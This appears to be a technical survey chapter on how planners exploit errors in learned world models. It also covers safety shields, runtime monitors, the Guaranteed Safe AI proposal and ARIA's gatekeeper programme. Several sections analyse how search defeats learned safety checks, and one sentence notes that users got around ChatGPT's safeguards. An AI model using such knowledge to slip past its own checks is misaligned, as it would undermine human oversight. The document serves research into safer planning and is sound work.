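The corrected descriptions still contained only 52% to 69% of the facts that mattered for the task, depending on the household and the complexity of the scene, and roughly 4% to 6% of the facts they did contain were false. Yet a classical planner could find a plan in at least 89% of cases, so a description can evidently support a plan while leaving out much of what is relevant. SCOPE can explore the home and try out objects before it plans, which may reveal some of the missing facts. Once it has a plan, it depends on the two reports. If exploration didn't reveal that a stove was hot, and the robot then successfully puts a plastic bowl on it, neither report gives the system a reason to add that fact.

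## How planners exploit the errors of their models

Every learned world model is wrong somewhere, and its errors can harm a planner in two ways. Small errors can accumulate over a rollout until its last states are far from what would really happen, even if the planner tests only one plan. The second problem, model exploitation, occurs when a planner compares many plans and picks the ones that score best, some of which score well only because the model is wrong about them. This can happen even when a rollout has a single step.

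### How errors accumulate

After the first step of a rollout, the model works from its own slightly wrong predictions. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives the standard bound on how the error grows:

e_{k+1} ≤ L · e_k + ε

Here e_k is the error after k steps, and ε is the largest error the model makes in one step from a correct state. L is the largest factor by which one predicted step can multiply the distance between two states.

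Suppose ε is 1 mm. For a cup sliding across a smooth table, L is about 1, because a cup that starts 1 mm too far left also ends about 1 mm too far left. After ten steps, the error is at most 10 mm. For a bottle that has begun to tip over, L might be 1.5, and the error after ten steps is at most 113 mm. For a ball rolling towards the bottom of a bowl, L might be 0.5, and the error never exceeds 2 mm. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) describes values above 1 as normal when a robot handles objects.

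The error in a plan's predicted score can grow faster than the error in its predicted state. If L is 1 and each step's reward error is proportional to its state error, reward errors of 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to 55 over ten steps and 210 over twenty. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives this quadratic growth. All these figures are upper bounds, and in practice some errors cancel out.

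A model could avoid accumulating errors by directly predicting the state ten steps ahead. But as *Beyond Myopic World Models* acknowledges, this shifts the difficulty to learning the combined effect of ten actions at once.

### How search selects errors

Suppose a planner compares five plans with a model whose errors average zero:

| Plan | True value | Model's error | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|
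| A | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| B | 7 | +1 | 8 |
| C | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | +5 | **9** |
| E | 3 | −3 | 0 |

The planner picks D, which is worth only half as much as A. The model greatly overestimates the value of the chosen plan, even though it does not overestimate plans in general. In 2006, the decision analysts Smith and Winkler named this effect the "optimizer's curse".

The more plans a planner compares, the more its model overrates the winner. If all candidates were equally good and the model's errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the model would overrate the winner among 10 candidates by about 1.5 on average, and the winner among 10,000 by about 3.9. The cross-entropy method (CEM) often scores thousands of candidates for a single decision.

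*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that any search method that keeps returning to the best-scoring actions also keeps returning to favourable errors. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) supports this with measurements. Every planner it tested overestimated its return (total reward), by 2.05 to 2.19 for 10-step plans and by 2.41 to 2.56 for 30-step plans. The paper found no evidence that combining gradients with sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone. Some of the overestimation was present before any search, because the researchers had fitted the value estimates to the better outcomes in the data.

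The accumulation and exploitation of model errors can also reinforce each other. Agrawal and colleagues describe how optimised actions push a rollout into states that were rare or absent in training. The model makes larger errors there, and these grow over the remaining steps.

### Models that rank policies in the wrong order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation by how a model ranks policies. Let J_T(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect in the real world, where T describes what each action does. Let J_T'(π) be the same quantity in the learned model T'. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π' for which

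J_T(π) > J_T(π') and J_T'(π') > J_T'(π)

Under this definition, a model is exploitable if some policy π is better than another policy π' in the world but worse in the model. A model that overrates every policy by 100 points is not exploitable, because it still ranks them correctly. Errors of 1 point make a model exploitable if they cause it to rank two policies in the wrong order when their true values differ by half a point.

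The paper's main theorem is that such a pair nearly always exists when the set of policies is rich enough. A policy here gives each action a probability in each state. The set is rich enough if it contains some policy together with all slight variations of it, such as turning left with a probability of 0.69 or 0.71 instead of 0.70. Then either all the policies rank the same in the model as in the world, or at least one pair ranks in opposite orders. The theorem excludes only cases where all policies have the same value in the world or all have the same value in the model.

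The proof uses small changes to a policy. If the direction of fastest improvement differs between the world and the model, some small change helps in one and hurts in the other, so the policies before and after that change are a reversed pair. The paper shows that if the two directions agree for every policy in the set, all the policies must have the same ranking in the world and the model.

Restricting the planner to good policies doesn't avoid the problem, since the theorem also applies to the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best one. It doesn't cover finite lists of policies, however. The paper gives an example of three policies that every possible world model ranks in the same order, so no modelling error could mislead a planner choosing among them.

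The definition follows one that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022 for reward hacking, where an agent scores well on a reward function that doesn't match what its designers wanted. In model exploitation, the agent can prefer the wrong policy even when the reward function is exactly right, because the model is wrong about what the agent's actions will do.

### How far ahead a model can safely look

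Since many reversals are too small to matter, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a weaker condition. A model is ε-exploitable if it reverses two policies and both differences in value are greater than ε. (This ε is a tolerance for lost reward, unlike the one-step error above.) If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, no such reversal can occur as long as the effective horizon is at most

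H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

A reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as an immediate one, where γ is the discount factor. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps when γ = 0.9. The model's worst-case error, δ, is the largest difference, across all states, actions and possible events at the next step, between an event's true probability and the model's predicted probability.

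For ε = 1, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. The safe horizon is 11 steps for a model with δ = 0.01 and 101 steps for one with δ = 0.0001. Making δ 100 times smaller therefore allows planning only about nine times as far ahead.

A small example reaches this limit exactly. An agent on a ledge receives a reward of 1 at every step until it falls. One action is safe, and the other has a 1% chance of causing a fall. The learned model swaps the two actions' risks, so δ is 0.01. With an effective horizon of 11, always taking the safe action is worth 11 and always taking the risky one is worth 10. An agent that plans with the model chooses the risky action and so loses 1 in value.

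The horizon grows slowly partly because ε stays fixed. A loss of 1 is 1/11 of the maximum total reward over 11 steps but only 1/101 of it over 101 steps. If the designer always accepted a loss of 1/11 of the maximum, the same formula would allow 1,001 steps for δ = 0.0001, 91 times the 11-step horizon.

The theorem on rankings proves only that a reversed pair exists. The reversal may be trivial, and a planner may never encounter the two policies. The formula for the horizon does limit the size of reversals, but it is usually too pessimistic. In the paper's two examples of exploitable models, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the theoretical limits were 8.79 and 8.52.

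Engineers also can't use the formula to certify a real robot, because nobody can measure a model's error for every state and action in a kitchen. A single situation in which the model is completely wrong raises δ to 1 and lowers the safe horizon to 2 steps for ε = 1. A model that returns only one prediction has this problem in every situation. If it predicts that a cup will stop at 30 cm and the cup stops at 30.1 cm, it has given the actual outcome a probability of zero, so δ is 1 even though the prediction was nearly right.

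### Plans that get worse as the search continues

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether planners run into harmful errors in practice, using three published latent world models. The title refers to adversarial examples, such as an image optimised until a classifier is confident that it shows a cat, although a person sees only blocks of colour. Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when carried out.

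Their clearest case is Wall, a task in which an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The world model was DINO-WM, and CEM refined the plan over 30 rounds with 300 candidates each. Evaluations normally run only the final plan, but the researchers ran the current plan after every round, starting from the beginning each time. The success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and to 0.28 when they extended the search to 60. Meanwhile, the model's predicted final distance from the goal kept falling.

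To find out why, they compared the predicted and true costs of 50 candidates from the same round. In round 10, on average 85% of the predicted difference between two candidates was real. By round 20, only 44% was, so the search was selecting mostly on the model's errors.

The researchers repeated the test on other tasks and with MPPI, a planner that also samples action sequences but averages them with weights based on their predicted performance. Cube and Push-T involve moving objects, Reacher involves moving a jointed arm, and the rest involve navigation.

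| World model | Task | Planner | Problems solved in some round | Of these, failed by the final plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 68% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 122 | 52% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | CEM | 137 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 32% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 151 | 17% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 152 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 104 | 14% |
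| LeWorldModel | Push-T | CEM | 178 | 8% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | CEM | 165 | 7% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 7% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 48 | 6% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 46 | 0% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0% |

Seven of the thirteen combinations later failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six on at most 8%. In all 82 problems on Wall and Cube where the researchers could compare a successful plan with a later one that failed, the model rated the failing plan as better. Chance might still explain a few losses, since an early plan can succeed through luck.

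Four of the seven affected combinations involve Wall, and Tian and colleagues traced DINO-WM's failures there to a fault in the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The model learned both rates and so underestimated how far an action moves the agent. The search therefore chose actions that were too large. After the researchers corrected the labels and trained the model further, CEM's final plans succeeded in 82% of problems and failed in only 5% of those already solved.

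The worst figures therefore reflect one faulty dataset more than world models in general. Still, the model's error on held-out data had looked normal, so the usual accuracy test had missed a fault that the planner's search found. The fault also can't explain the losses on Cube and Reacher, which are different tasks and were run with another model.

### Checking a plan against its own prediction

The model's own output barely helps to detect adversarial plans before the system carries them out. Tian and colleagues measured how often various scores rated a failing plan as more suspicious than a successful one, where guessing gives 0.5. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did no better than guessing. This makes sense because the search has already selected plans whose predicted final states look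 like the goal.

Restricting actions to the range in the training data raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52 but lowered it on Cube and TwoRoom. On Cube, only 3% of the planned actions were outside that range before the restriction, so most bad plans must have combined actions within the range in ways that the model mispredicted.

The researchers' own remedy, the round-trip check, tests whether the planned actions match the movement that the model predicts. The world models in the study predict one state for every block of five actions. A small extra network g receives two consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them. The check then calculates the average mismatch over the n blocks of a plan:

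r = (1/n) Σ_t ‖g(z_t, z_{t+1}) − s(a_t)‖²

Here z_t and z_{t+1} are the predicted states before and after block t, and s(a_t) is the sum of the planned actions in that block. If the plan moves the agent 5 units to the right but the predicted states look like a movement of 3 units, the mismatch for that block is 2² = 4. The planner multiplies r by a weight and adds the result to the predicted cost of each candidate.

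The check uses sums because the two states don't determine the individual actions. An agent that moves 2 cm in the first action and then waits ends up in the same place as one that waits and then moves 2 cm in the last action. On TwoRoom, a network trained to recover each action separately did no better than guessing the average.

With the round-trip check, success on Wall rose from 0.39 to 0.76, nearly as high as with corrected labels. On Cube, it rose from 0.64 to 0.79, and from 0.56 to 0.94 for MPPI with JEPA-WM. On Reacher, it rose only from 0.37 to 0.41. The extra network took minutes to train and added 0.2% to the planning time on Wall and 3.1% on Cube. Success on Wall would have been only 0.56 if CEM had stopped at its best round, and it was 0.45 when CEM sampled three times as many candidates.

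The check can lower the success rate when the planner was already sound. On Push-T with JEPA-WM, the rate fell from 0.67 to 0.52, and on PointMaze it fell from 1.00 to 0.92. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend the check only for planners that lose many solved problems. Finding out whether a planner does this requires carrying out the plan from every round, including the bad ones, which is easy in a simulator but not with a robot that could break something.

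The check also covers only one kind of error. Suppose a model predicts a robot arm's movement correctly but wrongly predicts that a glass will survive a fall. The actions and the predicted movement would match, so the plan could pass the check.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar actions

A more general approach is to lower a plan's score wherever the model might be wrong. The usual way to estimate where the model might be wrong is to train an ensemble, several models that start from different random weights. The models should make similar predictions where training data is plentiful and tend to disagree where it is scarce.

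In the example with five plans, suppose that the planner subtracts a penalty exactly as large as the model's error:

| Plan | True value | Predicted value | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 1 | **7** |
| C | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

The planner now picks B, which is nearly as good as A. No plan's score is higher than its true value, so the chosen plan can't turn out worse than its score. This holds as long as every penalty is at least as large as the error. But if all the models in the ensemble made the same mistake about D, their predictions would agree. The penalty might then be only 1, which would give D a score of 8, and the planner would pick it again.

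*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. MOPO trains a policy inside the model with the reward r − λu, where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues proved that a policy's total penalised reward in the model never exceeds its true total reward, provided that u is never smaller than the actual error. In practice, they set λ by hand and used the largest uncertainty estimate from any model in the ensemble as u, which isn't guaranteed to meet that condition.

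MOPO scored higher than MBPO, the penalty-free method it builds on, on 11 of 12 datasets of simulated walking and running. On the scale used, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. On the remaining dataset, which mixed expert and mediocre recordings of a hopping robot, MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO 56.0, while imitating the recordings scored 111.9. The penalty still lets the policy go beyond what the recordings show. From recordings of a simulated animal running, MOPO learned to make it jump, and its return of about 4,017 was more than twice that of the best recording.

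*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) sets a hard limit on model disagreement instead. When any two of four models disagree by more than a threshold, the rollout enters a state called HALT, where it stays and receives a large penalty. Without this limit, policies on three of the four simulated bodies improved at first, then quickly got worse after a few hundred rounds of training, much like CEM's plans on Wall. With it, they improved almost steadily. The results depended heavily on the data. A four-legged robot reached a return of 3,663 when the recordings came from a partly trained policy, but only 1,001 with recordings of random movements.

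Ensembles multiply the computation needed for training and prediction, and they can miss errors that their members share. When Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five predictors on Wall, the success rate was 0.61, compared with 0.76 for the round-trip check. Models trained on the same wrong labels would presumably make similar errors.

Pessimism also prevents a system from discovering better actions. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines. The recordings cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, an agent stays with that machine forever, even if the other always pays. The paper's agent instead treats each model in the ensemble as a world it might be in. It briefly tries the second machine and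 keeps whichever pays more. Trying an unfamiliar action is more dangerous near lava than at a slot machine.

### Short rollouts and their costs

Short rollouts directly limit how much error accumulates. MBPO, for example, starts its rollouts from recorded states and runs them for a fixed number of steps. Replanning from new observations, as in model-predictive control, also keeps errors from accumulating. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists conservative planning horizons and ensembles among the useful remedies but concludes that none of them eliminates the problem.

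The shorter the rollout, the more a plan's score depends on a value network's estimate of later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.13 after 200. Ni and colleagues found that short rollouts led to severe overestimation in their system, which has no penalty for uncertainty. They therefore used longer rollouts, often 64 to 512 steps, and cut each one off where the ensemble became too uncertain. Their method was about as good as the leading pessimistic ones across 33 datasets and set new records on 7. It did best on realistic tasks when the recordings were of poor quality.

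A short rollout may also end too far from the goal to show which plan is best. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) separated this problem from model error by replacing the learned model with the exact simulator. On 16 simulated robot tasks, the planner looked five steps ahead and chose the actions that ended closest to a target. It succeeded in 92% of cases when the target was five steps away but only 41% when it was twenty steps away. The learned model achieved 40% at twenty steps, so model error accounted for almost none of the failures at that distance. They came from the planner's score, which rewards getting closer to the target immediately, although a robot may first have to move its gripper away to get a better hold.

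For distant goals, replanning raised success only from 23% to 30%. Extending the rollouts as far as the goal raised it to 47%, and supplying nearby intermediate goals from an expert raised it to 76%. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) also found that prediction error did not cause LeWorldModel's failures on TwoRoom. The planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away and 26% of goals 100 steps away, and the least accurate of three versions of the model did best at the longer distance.

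Replanning helps more when a bad plan does no lasting damage. On Wall, where the standard procedure stops each search after 10 rounds, CEM solved 88% of problems when it could make a second plan, and the round-trip check added only one percentage point. On Cube, the check raised success from 70% to 81% even with replanning. As with the changed door in Two Rooms, replanning doesn't correct the model, so the next plan can exploit the same kind of error.

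Agrawal and colleagues had the planner produce plans, found out what the planned actions really do, and trained the model further on the results. This corrects the model's errors where the search finds them, but it requires either a simulator or letting the robot carry out bad plans.

### Searching among fewer plans

A planner that considers only plausible plans has fewer chances to exploit the model. *Back on Track* (2026) samples candidates around the action that an existing policy would take, which its authors say reduces exploitation without eliminating it. *CriticJEPA* (2026) has a separate component propose plans and uses the world model mainly to judge them. Alrasheed and colleagues had their model choose among eight actions proposed by a robot policy, which raised that policy's success rate from 65% to 77%. But the planner may never consider a good plan that is unlike anything the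 policy would do.

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, keep the wider search but add a check before the robot acts. Their system, SPOWL, carries out a planned action only if it is predicted to earn at least as much reward as a cautious policy's action and cause no more safety violations. Otherwise, the system follows the policy. Both predictions come from learned networks, so an action wrongly predicted to be rewarding and safe would still pass.

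## Checking imagined plans against safety rules

Unlike SPOWL, which checks actions with learned networks, a shield uses an explicit specification and, in its original form, a handwritten world model. It blocks or replaces any action that the model predicts could violate the specification, regardless of which policy or planner proposed it.

### How a shield decides

In the temporal logic used for Two Rooms, the specification "never touch lava" is G NOT on_lava, and a violation is F on_lava. On a slippery floor an agent can't always rule out a violation, so the shield works with probabilities. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards:

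risk(s, a) = Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) · V(s')

Here P(s' | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s', and V(s') is the lowest probability of violation that any policy can achieve from s'. The shield allows the action if its risk is at most a threshold δ.

Suppose the button's cell in Two Rooms (row 3, column 3) and the cell just east of it are slippery. Every move from either cell has a 10% chance of sliding the agent one cell south instead. As before, lava lies directly south of the button.

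To find V, a program starts with 1 for lava and 0 for every other cell. It then repeatedly replaces each floor cell's number with the lowest risk among the four moves, until nothing changes. The button's number becomes 0.1, because even the safest move from it can end on the lava. The other floor cells stay at 0, because the agent can always walk away. The risks of individual moves near the lava are then:

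| Agent's cell | West | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3, column 4 (east of the button) | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3, column 3 (the button) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Row 4, column 4 (east of the lava) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2, column 3 (north of the button) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The 0.09 is the 90% chance of reaching the button multiplied by the 10% chance of then sliding off it. With δ = 0.1, the shield blocks only the two moves in the table that lead straight onto the lava. With δ = 0.05, it also blocks every move onto the button, so the door never opens and the agent never reaches the goal. If an agent starts on the button with δ = 0.05, no move meets the threshold, so the shield allows the least risky moves, which are west, north and east.

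A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. Post-shields work with any learning algorithm, but they can bias what the agent learns, because the action carried out may not be the one the agent picked.

Pranger and Könighofer tested shields in MiniGridSafe, their extension of MiniGrid with slippery tiles and moving adversaries. A program translates each level into a formal model, so the shield's model matches the game exactly. In one level, the agent has to reach a goal past lava on tiles where it slips with a probability of 0.1. They trained agents with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and without a shield, five times each. The shielded agents earned high rewards early and touched the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but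 it slid into the lava throughout training.

In another level, an adversary patrols the grid and tries to catch the agent. The shield assumed that the adversary would always make the worst possible move, and it used a threshold of 0. The agent with the shield quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary, while the agent without it never learned to avoid being caught.

These shields receive the true state of the game. In most other settings, someone must supply a function that translates observations into states of the formal model. In Two Rooms, that function is the encoder. If the encoder swaps the lava and the button, as in the earlier example, the shield guards the wrong cell. Pranger and Könighofer's tool also has to list every state separately, which limits it to small problems.

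### Small risks that add up

A threshold limits the risk of each action but not the total risk over many actions. With δ = 0.1, the shield in the example allows every step of each visit to the button, no matter how many visits the agent makes. Each visit has at least a 10% chance of ending on the lava, so an agent that attempts ten visits has at least a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of touching it.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always enforce a limit on total risk without sometimes blocking a policy that respects it. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and a coin toss sends a robot into a left or a right corridor. Each corridor has a safe path and a shortcut that always ends in lava. A robot that takes the shortcut only in the left corridor has a total risk of 0.5, which is acceptable, and so does a robot that takes it only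 in the right. To avoid blocking either robot, the shield has to allow both shortcuts. But then it also allows a robot that takes the shortcut whichever corridor it enters, and that robot always ends in lava. The shield can't tell these robots apart because it observes only the corridor that the coin picked. The conflict disappears when the limit is zero, since both shortcuts are then forbidden.

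Heck and colleagues prioritized enforcing the limit and looked for shields that block as little as possible. Their online shield starts by allowing only the safest actions and records the agent's other choices, along with everything that happened before each one. After each episode, it adds these choices to its list of allowed actions one at a time, but only if the most dangerous policy that the longer list permits would still respect the limit. It has to wait until the episode is over because a shield that updated its list at every step would allow whichever shortcut the robot had just reached.

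The table shows results for agents trained only for reward. The first number in each cell is the probability of a violation, and the percentage is the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The classical shield allows only actions that keep the risk as low as possible, and the step-wise shield limits the risk each action may add.

| Task | Limit | No shield | Classical | Step-wise | Online |
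|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0 (2%) | 0 (2%) | 0.100 (20%) |
| Power management | 0.2 | 0.479 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.062 (87%) |
| Drone delivery | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0 (21%) | 0.240 (100%) | 0.160 (54%) |

In these three cases, the step-wise shield either blocked as much as the classical one or blocked nothing and broke the limit. But the online shield isn't always better. For a delivery drone that moved at random, the online shield allowed 72% of actions, the same as the classical shield, while the step-wise shield allowed 84% and stayed well within the limit of 0.2. All the guarantees assume that the shield knows the exact probability of every outcome.

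### Looking several steps ahead

When a shield blocks an action, it has to choose a replacement. Stopping is a common choice, but it can leave a robot stuck in front of an obstacle forever. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes a shield that intervenes earlier, as soon as the agent's policy could lead to an unsafe state within a set number of steps. The shield then simulates moves through nearby cells with unsafe actions already replaced, updates its estimates of how good each action is, and picks one that is safe and promising.

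The researchers trained an agent on a small grid and then put new obstacles in its path. With a conventional shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop", the agent never reached the goal. With a predictive shield set to the shortest horizon, it got stuck in a loop. When the shield looked one step further ahead, the agent found a way round, on paths about 6% longer than the shortest possible. Another step reduced the excess to 5%. Computation rose from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds per move.

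The longer horizon made the agent more successful but no safer. The safety guarantee came from a fallback controller that every shielded version had. The researchers assumed somebody would provide this controller.

The method doesn't yet handle freely moving obstacles. If an obstacle can move one cell per step, it could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of a 7-by-7 grid. A shield that rules out every cell the obstacle could occupy soon leaves the agent with few allowed moves.

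### When the model is learned

Nobody can write down the probability of every outcome for a robot that works from camera images, so its shield has to use a learned model. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) study how this affects the safety guarantee in *RECREG*. Their shield divides a total risk budget among the steps; for example, a budget of 4% over 40 steps gives each step 0.1%. When a proposed action would exceed its share, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations acts instead. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the total risk stays within the budget as long as the backup policy is safe enough at the start and the shield estimates each risk correctly.

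A learned model can meet the second condition if it has seen enough data. Their theorem requires the system to have tried every action in every state a number of times proportional to

(H / ε)² · |S|

where H is the horizon, ε is the risk allowed per step and |S| is the number of states, with a further logarithmic factor. For Two Rooms, with its 270 possible states, H = 40 and ε = 0.001, the expression comes to about 430 billion tries for each action in each state. Some of those actions are steps onto the lava. This is a worst-case bound, and far fewer tries may be enough in practice, but a guarantee that covers practice would need a different proof. The formula for a safe planning horizon had a similar problem, since it also depended on the model's error in every state.

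The method behaved almost as the theory predicts when it had exact models of four small tasks. The measured probability of staying safe was 99.7% or higher on three of them, where the targets were 95% and 99%. On the fourth it was 95.1%, below the target of 96% but within the sampling error.

For images, Goodall and Belardinelli used DreamerV3 and trained it to also predict a cost from each latent state. The cost is 1 if the specification has been violated and 0 otherwise. To check an action, the system imagines taking it and then following the backup policy for a fixed number of steps. It does this many times in parallel and uses the predicted costs to estimate the probability of a violation. Latent shielding, an earlier method by He and colleagues, is similar but imagines the agent continuing with its current policy. SafeDreamer, another system built on Dreamer, uses predicted costs in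 planning and training instead of adding a separate shield.

The researchers tested their method on Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine that rescues divers. One specification required the submarine never to be hit, never to run out of oxygen, and to surface only with a diver on board. Another required it to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. In both cases, the shielded agent rarely broke the specification and scored higher than agents using two other safety methods built on DreamerV3. The 30-step rule is the more informative test, because the first specification roughly describes good play and DreamerV3 rarely broke it even without a safety method.

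Methods like these reduce violations but can't guarantee that none will happen. Part of the uncertainty comes from sampling. If 100 imagined futures contain no violation, the risk in the model could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). To show that it is below 0.1%, the system would need about 3,000 violation-free futures for every action it checks. More computation can solve that problem, but the result is still only the risk in the model, which may differ from the real risk. The network learns to predict costs from violations in its training data, so it may assign a low cost to a hazard that is missing from that data or from the latent state.

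Search makes such mistakes more likely to matter. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans, of which 900 are dangerous, and the safety check rejects 99% of the dangerous ones. Nine dangerous plans remain, along with the 100 safe ones. If the dangerous plans are shortcuts with higher predicted rewards, the planner will pick one of the nine. This is another case of model exploitation, in which the planner exploits errors in the safety check.

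### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose checking AI systems of all kinds, including ones more capable than people, against explicit models and specifications. The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They argue that testing can reveal failures but can't show that none remain. For example, OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

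The design has three parts. A world model predicts what the AI system's outputs would cause, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model. The AI system can remain a black box. It could help write a proof that it meets the specification, because a small, trusted program can check the proof afterwards.

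The strongest guarantee would be a proof that, in the model, the system never violates the specification. A proven upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit which becomes exact with enough computation, would also count as a guarantee in the paper. The paper has a separate scale for each part, and the table gives some of the levels.

| Part | Low on the scale | In the middle | High on the scale |
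|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can read | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be consistent with the laws of physics |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 4: logical formulas with neural networks to ground their terms | 7: everything that people might want in all contexts |
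| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 5: automated attacks that also examine the system's internal states | 9: a proven limit on the probability of failure |

The formula F at_goal in Two Rooms is built like a level 4 specification, because a neural network determines where the goal is. A Dreamer model is a level 1 world model, so combining it with a level 9 verifier would produce a sound proof about a simulator that may be inaccurate.

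### Disputes over models of people, harm and proof

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the proposal, names an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive critiques. Much of the argument is about human psychology. One critic who commented on the post doubts that anyone can model everything human psychology might do, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Without such a model, developers can't verify much about a system that talks to people, trades or gives advice.

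Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model can list a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do, and the verifier can require the system to be safe for all of them. A shield treats an adversary on a grid the same way, and the approach has the same drawback as Jin and colleagues' moving obstacle. A set that includes everything a person might do after reading a message will include something harmful for almost any message, so almost none would pass. A narrower set lets more messages through but may leave out what the person actually does.

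They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That doesn't quite follow, because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every plan the system might carry out. The system's own model could also be accurate but unreadable, and they concede that people may have to choose between accuracy and readability when modelling human behaviour.

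A specification can also leave out a harm. "Harm" is too vague to formalise easily, and a measurable substitute may stop matching it once a planner optimises against the substitute. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a summary of research priorities in AI safety, defines verification as showing that a system meets its specification, and validation as making sure that the specification and the system meet people's needs. A proof that a robot never touches lava is verification, but the robot could still break a vase if the specification doesn't cover vases.

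Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with narrow specifications, such as requiring that a DNA synthesiser can't produce certain pathogens. For broader specifications, AI systems could propose additions and look for cases where two candidates give different results. They point out that most other approaches to AI safety face the same difficulty of formalising what a system should do. But a harm left out of the specification may do more damage when people trust the system because it comes with a proof.

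The remaining dispute is about how useful a proof is when the model is wrong. Dickson describes the approach as promising failure rates of effectively 0% for complex systems in the physical world. Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that it requires only a measurable limit on the probability of harm. The paper gives a simple way to account for model errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 96% over 40 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The guarantee therefore depends on how well people can estimate ε from tests or knowledge of the domain.

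The proposal therefore includes monitoring. If observations contradict the world model, a simpler backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. A critic commenting on the post likes the monitoring but calls it "entirely pointless" for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. That seems too harsh, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring tests whether it is. The main weakness of monitoring is that it may detect an error too late. If a floor is more slippery than the model predicted, the monitor may not detect this until the robot is already sliding onto the lava.

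### ARIA's change of course

The best-funded attempt to build such a system has already moved away from part of the original plan. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. ARIA set out to show that AI could run critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

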